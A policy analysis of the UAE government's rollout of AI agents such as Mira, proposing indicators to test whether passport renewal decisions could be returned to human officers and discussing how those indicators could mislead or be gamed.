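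The red line is hard to apply to residence permits because approving one rarely hurts anyone, but refusing one could lead to a foreign worker losing his job. Residence renewals for family members are among the services planned for Mira, the government's new AI assistant. An agent could stay within the rule by approving straightforward renewals and passing every possible refusal to an officer, but no official seems to have explained whether it will work this way.

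A design guide from August requires agents to get the customer's approval before acting. Customers must be able to object or correct mistakes, and an employee must take over exceptional cases (Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026)). The customer's approval prevents agents from filing unwanted applications, but it does not give any official a chance to review the result.

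Al Olama said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice-president, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, runs it. In each ministry, the minister leads a team that sets its own targets and indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Every federal agent must connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which logs its actions and reasoning for people and other AI agents to audit.

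### What was running by November 2026

The government launched its first four agents in May, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as helping staff find information, check data or work faster. Al Gergawi's ministry had about 140 AI assistants at the time. The Cabinet later adopted a system of 32 AI advisers that assess proposals and recommend what to do, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*.

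Mira is more ambitious because it carries out transactions for the public. Ministers demonstrated it on 23 November, but people cannot use it until March 2027. Officials say it will offer all government services before the end of that year (Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026)). Some procedures may still need action from the responsible government body.

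None of these descriptions shows an agent making final decisions about citizens by itself. The government does not appear to have published what share of its work it has moved to agents so far.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The government expects lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. Al Olama argues that countries adopting agents early will lead international rankings while others fall behind. In Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026), Al Gergawi says AI frees people's time and does not replace them. He wants 80,000 trained federal employees to produce as much as 800,000.

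That ambition affects reversibility. If the government produced ten times as much, it would need another 720,000 employees to maintain that output without AI. If its workload stayed the same, 8,000 people could handle it with AI, and a return to human work would depend on whether the other 72,000 still worked there and still knew how to do it.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh called the plan reckless within weeks of the announcement. They point to the Netherlands, where a self-learning system led to false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against about 35,000 families. They expect AI agents to repeat mistakes thousands of times before anyone notices, to act in long sequences that nobody can trace afterwards, and to leave it to citizens to prove the state wrong.

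Ramos and Stojmenova Duh object to the government's announced plan to judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI, calling speed of adoption "a vendor's metric". They infer their other criticisms from different systems. The Dutch software and Robodebt produced claims that people owed money, whereas the agents the UAE has launched so far mostly help staff, and Mira is meant to handle requests that people make themselves. The comparison would be much closer if the tax agent began issuing its own assessments.

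They also predict that nobody will be able to tell who made a decision, and that citizens will have no recourse. Al Olama's statement about responsibility and the August guide, which both came after they wrote, answer these predictions in principle. But neither shows what will happen in practice, for example when someone tries to find out why their pension has stopped.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh do not claim that the UAE would be unable to abandon the plan, so anyone who wants to test that claim has to formulate it first.

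### A claim about passports that could turn out false

Passport renewal is convenient to test because officers still do it and Al Olama considers it suitable for agents. At Abu Dhabi's main airport, officers renew a passport in under five minutes. Dubai's airport counter takes as little as seven minutes, down from 35 a few years ago, according to Khaleej Times' *Reached airport with passport nearing expiry?* (2026). Gulf News' *Meet Mira* describes a demonstration in which the assistant found a family's expired passports and submitted the renewals.

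A testable claim would be that on 30 April 2028, the head of the federal identity authority will have less than a 90% chance of successfully taking AI out of passport renewal decisions. Success would mean that within six months, officers decide all renewals without AI, at a cost of at most 10 million dirhams and with no more errors than in early 2027.

The six-month figure comes from passport rules. Citizens may renew a passport when it has a year or less left, and many countries admit only visitors whose passports have at least six months left. Someone who applies on the first possible day can wait about six months before the delay starts to limit where she can travel. The budget is invented, and all the thresholds below are illustrative.

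| Indicator | Baseline to record by February 2027 | Supports the claim in April 2028 | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decide | Every post whose holder can approve, refuse or reopen a renewal, and any step that only software can take | No officer can issue a passport unless the agent agrees | Officers on every shift can do so, and some did in the past month |
| Errors caught in review | Share of planted errors that officers catch | Less than half the baseline share | Within 10 percentage points of the baseline |
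| Staff able to do the work | Officers who pass a test without AI, listed by year of training | Enough for less than half of all renewals | Enough for all of them |
| Time to restore | Normal volume, waiting time and error rate | A trial implies more than six months | A trial implies less than three months |
| Reversals on appeal | Refusals, challenges, share reversed, days taken and who decided | Most successful challenges take over 60 days, or only software considers them | An officer settles most of them within a week |
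| Cost of leaving the supplier | Exit terms, ownership of data and a priced plan for working without AI | More than 10 million dirhams, or the supplier may stop at once | Less than 5 million, with at least six months of continued service |

The first row adapts RAND's coalition metrics to a single service. The authority should measure all six before Mira opens to the public in March 2027, and repeat the cheaper measurements every three months. Early in 2028 it should run a restoration test at a passport centre chosen at random. It should publish the thresholds before it starts, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

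Some rows count for more than others. Officers who catch few planted errors are supervising the agent poorly, but they might still decide cases well themselves. Slow appeals also show that control is weak now, but they don't show that it can't be restored. The legal power to decide counts for more, because without it the head of the authority could not take the decisions back, however many good officers she had.

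Even the number of staff can be misleading. If the service receives 20,000 renewals a month and each officer can decide 400, it needs 50 officers. Having only 18 who can work without AI by April 2028 would support the claim. But if the authority could train eight more a month and keep the agent running in the meantime, it would have all 50 after four months. The claim would then be false, provided the cost and error rate also stayed within the limits.

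A full return to human decisions within the deadline, budget and error limit would outweigh every other result. Results between the two columns of thresholds would leave the question open, and the authority should report that it is unresolved.

### Readings with innocent or misleading causes

The reported share of services run by agents could rise without any change in the work. If agents run four of a ministry's ten services, the share is 40%. Merging three of the other six into one leaves eight services and raises the share to 50%. The government could also count transactions instead of services, and a few popular renewals might then make up half the total. An outsider should save the list of services from early 2027 and track those same services to the end.

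Mira creates a bigger problem of this kind. If it offers every service by the end of 2027, the government could say that agentic AI "supports" 100% of its services, even if an officer still made every decision. The share of decisions that take effect before an official looks at them would be a much more informative measure.

The number of officers may fall for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 2025 the UAE began letting citizens renew a passport a year before it expires instead of six months before. That rule could have brought forward up to six months' worth of renewals, after which the workload would return to normal. If an authority hired extra staff for the rush and later let them go, it would look as if software had replaced them. Services among the 30% that Al Olama excluded from AI could provide a comparison, although they are riskier and may have different staffing needs.

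The cause of the cuts matters little to whether people could take the work back, because the authority would be short of officers whether or not AI led to the cuts.

A low override rate is ambiguous too. The new strategy aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%, which presumably means 90% fewer errors. If the agents achieved that, overrides would fall sharply even with officers as careful as before. Planting errors in the agents' work and counting how many the officers catch could show whether they are still as careful.

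### When indicators are combined

If officials average the six indicators into one score, the result can hide a shortage of capable staff. For example, if five indicators score 95 out of 100 and the number of capable staff scores 5, the average is 80, even though almost nobody is available to do the work.

Raising an alarm whenever any one indicator looks bad has the opposite problem of producing too many false alarms. If each indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each quarterly round, and these chances are independent, six indicators have a 26% chance of producing at least one in a single round and a 79% chance over five rounds. The authority should repeat a worrying measurement before acting on it, unless waiting would be dangerous.

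Combining different kinds of case can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, an agent takes over the simple renewals and leaves officers with the difficult ones, such as those with conflicting identity records.

| | Simple renewals | Difficult renewals | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Officers: 90 errors in 9,000 (1%) | Officers: 100 errors in 1,000 (10%) | 190 |
| 2028 | Agent: 135 errors in 9,000 (1.5%) | Officers: 80 errors in 1,000 (8%) | 215 |

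Officers used to handle the simple cases better than the agent does now, and they have improved on the difficult ones. But a summary for 2028 would show an error rate of 1.5% for the agent and 8% for the officers, making the officers seem more than five times worse. A minister who saw only the summary might lose all interest in bringing officers back. Comparing error rates separately for simple and difficult cases would avoid this, and so would giving officers a random sample of the simple cases.

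### When an indicator becomes a target

The UAE's plan gives officials strong reasons to produce favorable figures. Ministers are assessed partly on how fast they adopt AI, and the teams they lead set the targets and indicators for their ministries. Even an honest minister could choose measures that are easy to satisfy, by preferring those her ministry already collects.

The government links AI training to promotions and appraisals. Al Olama said in October that half of federal employees had completed it, and the rest are due to finish by August 2027. The share trained should therefore reach nearly 100%, but it measures only whether people can work with agents. A passport officer could pass every course and still be unable to recognise a forged birth certificate without an agent's help.

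Each indicator in the passport plan could go wrong once somebody's career depended on it:

- Managers could raise the catch rate by planting easier errors.
- They could keep one excellent team for restoration tests and let everyone else's skills decline.
- Making it harder to appeal would reduce the number of reversals.
- If the agent approved nearly everyone, there would be hardly any refusals to appeal against, and the service would also look faster.

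An outside auditor could prevent much of this by choosing the test cases, officers and dates at random. Managers should not learn the dates far in advance, although the centre would need enough notice to protect travellers. It would also help to pair indicators when improving one tends to worsen the other, such as processing speed and the number of wrongly issued passports.

FedAI, the government's shared platform for agents, will offer a choice of commercial and open-source models, and the strategy's target is for at least 90% of agents to run on secure government infrastructure. This should make it easier to replace one model with another. But, as with banks' exit plans, changing suppliers cheaply would not return any decisions to people, so the indicator in the table measures the cost of working without AI rather than the cost of leaving a supplier.

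Suppliers will also shape what staff learn. Nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, will help train federal employees, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). These companies have much more reason to teach staff how to use agents than how to work without them.

### What outsiders can see

The government reports that federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 digital services in 2025, and that 92% of customers were satisfied with the priority services. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government has also announced how many employees it will train and that 17 companies have joined FedAI. Airport waiting times are public, which gives outsiders a rough baseline for speed.

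These figures are little help in judging reversibility. Satisfaction might rise because Mira is pleasant to use, even if nobody at the passport office could do the work Mira does.

| Needed figure | What is public | Who probably holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide | General rules and a few examples | The ministries and those who run the control tower |
| Errors caught in review | Apparently nothing | Perhaps nobody, unless ministries plant errors |
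| Staff able to do the work | Numbers trained to use AI | Perhaps nobody, unless ministries test staff without it |
| Time to restore | Current waiting times at some counters | Nobody, until a ministry runs a trial |
| Reversals on appeal | Apparently no figures for agents' decisions | The ministries |
| Cost of leaving the supplier | The names of some suppliers | The ministries, FedAI and the suppliers |

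The control tower's logs could show how often officers change an agent's decision and how long they spend on it. Outsiders cannot see these logs, and the government has not published the map that sorts services into the 70% and the 30%. Even complete logs could not show whether the officers would cope if the agents stopped, because they would only record what agents and officers did.

Three of the six figures may not exist yet, in which case ministries could not simply publish them and would have to plant the errors, test the staff and run the trial. The first of these measurements would be most useful before March 2027, because a later baseline for passports would already include Mira's effects.
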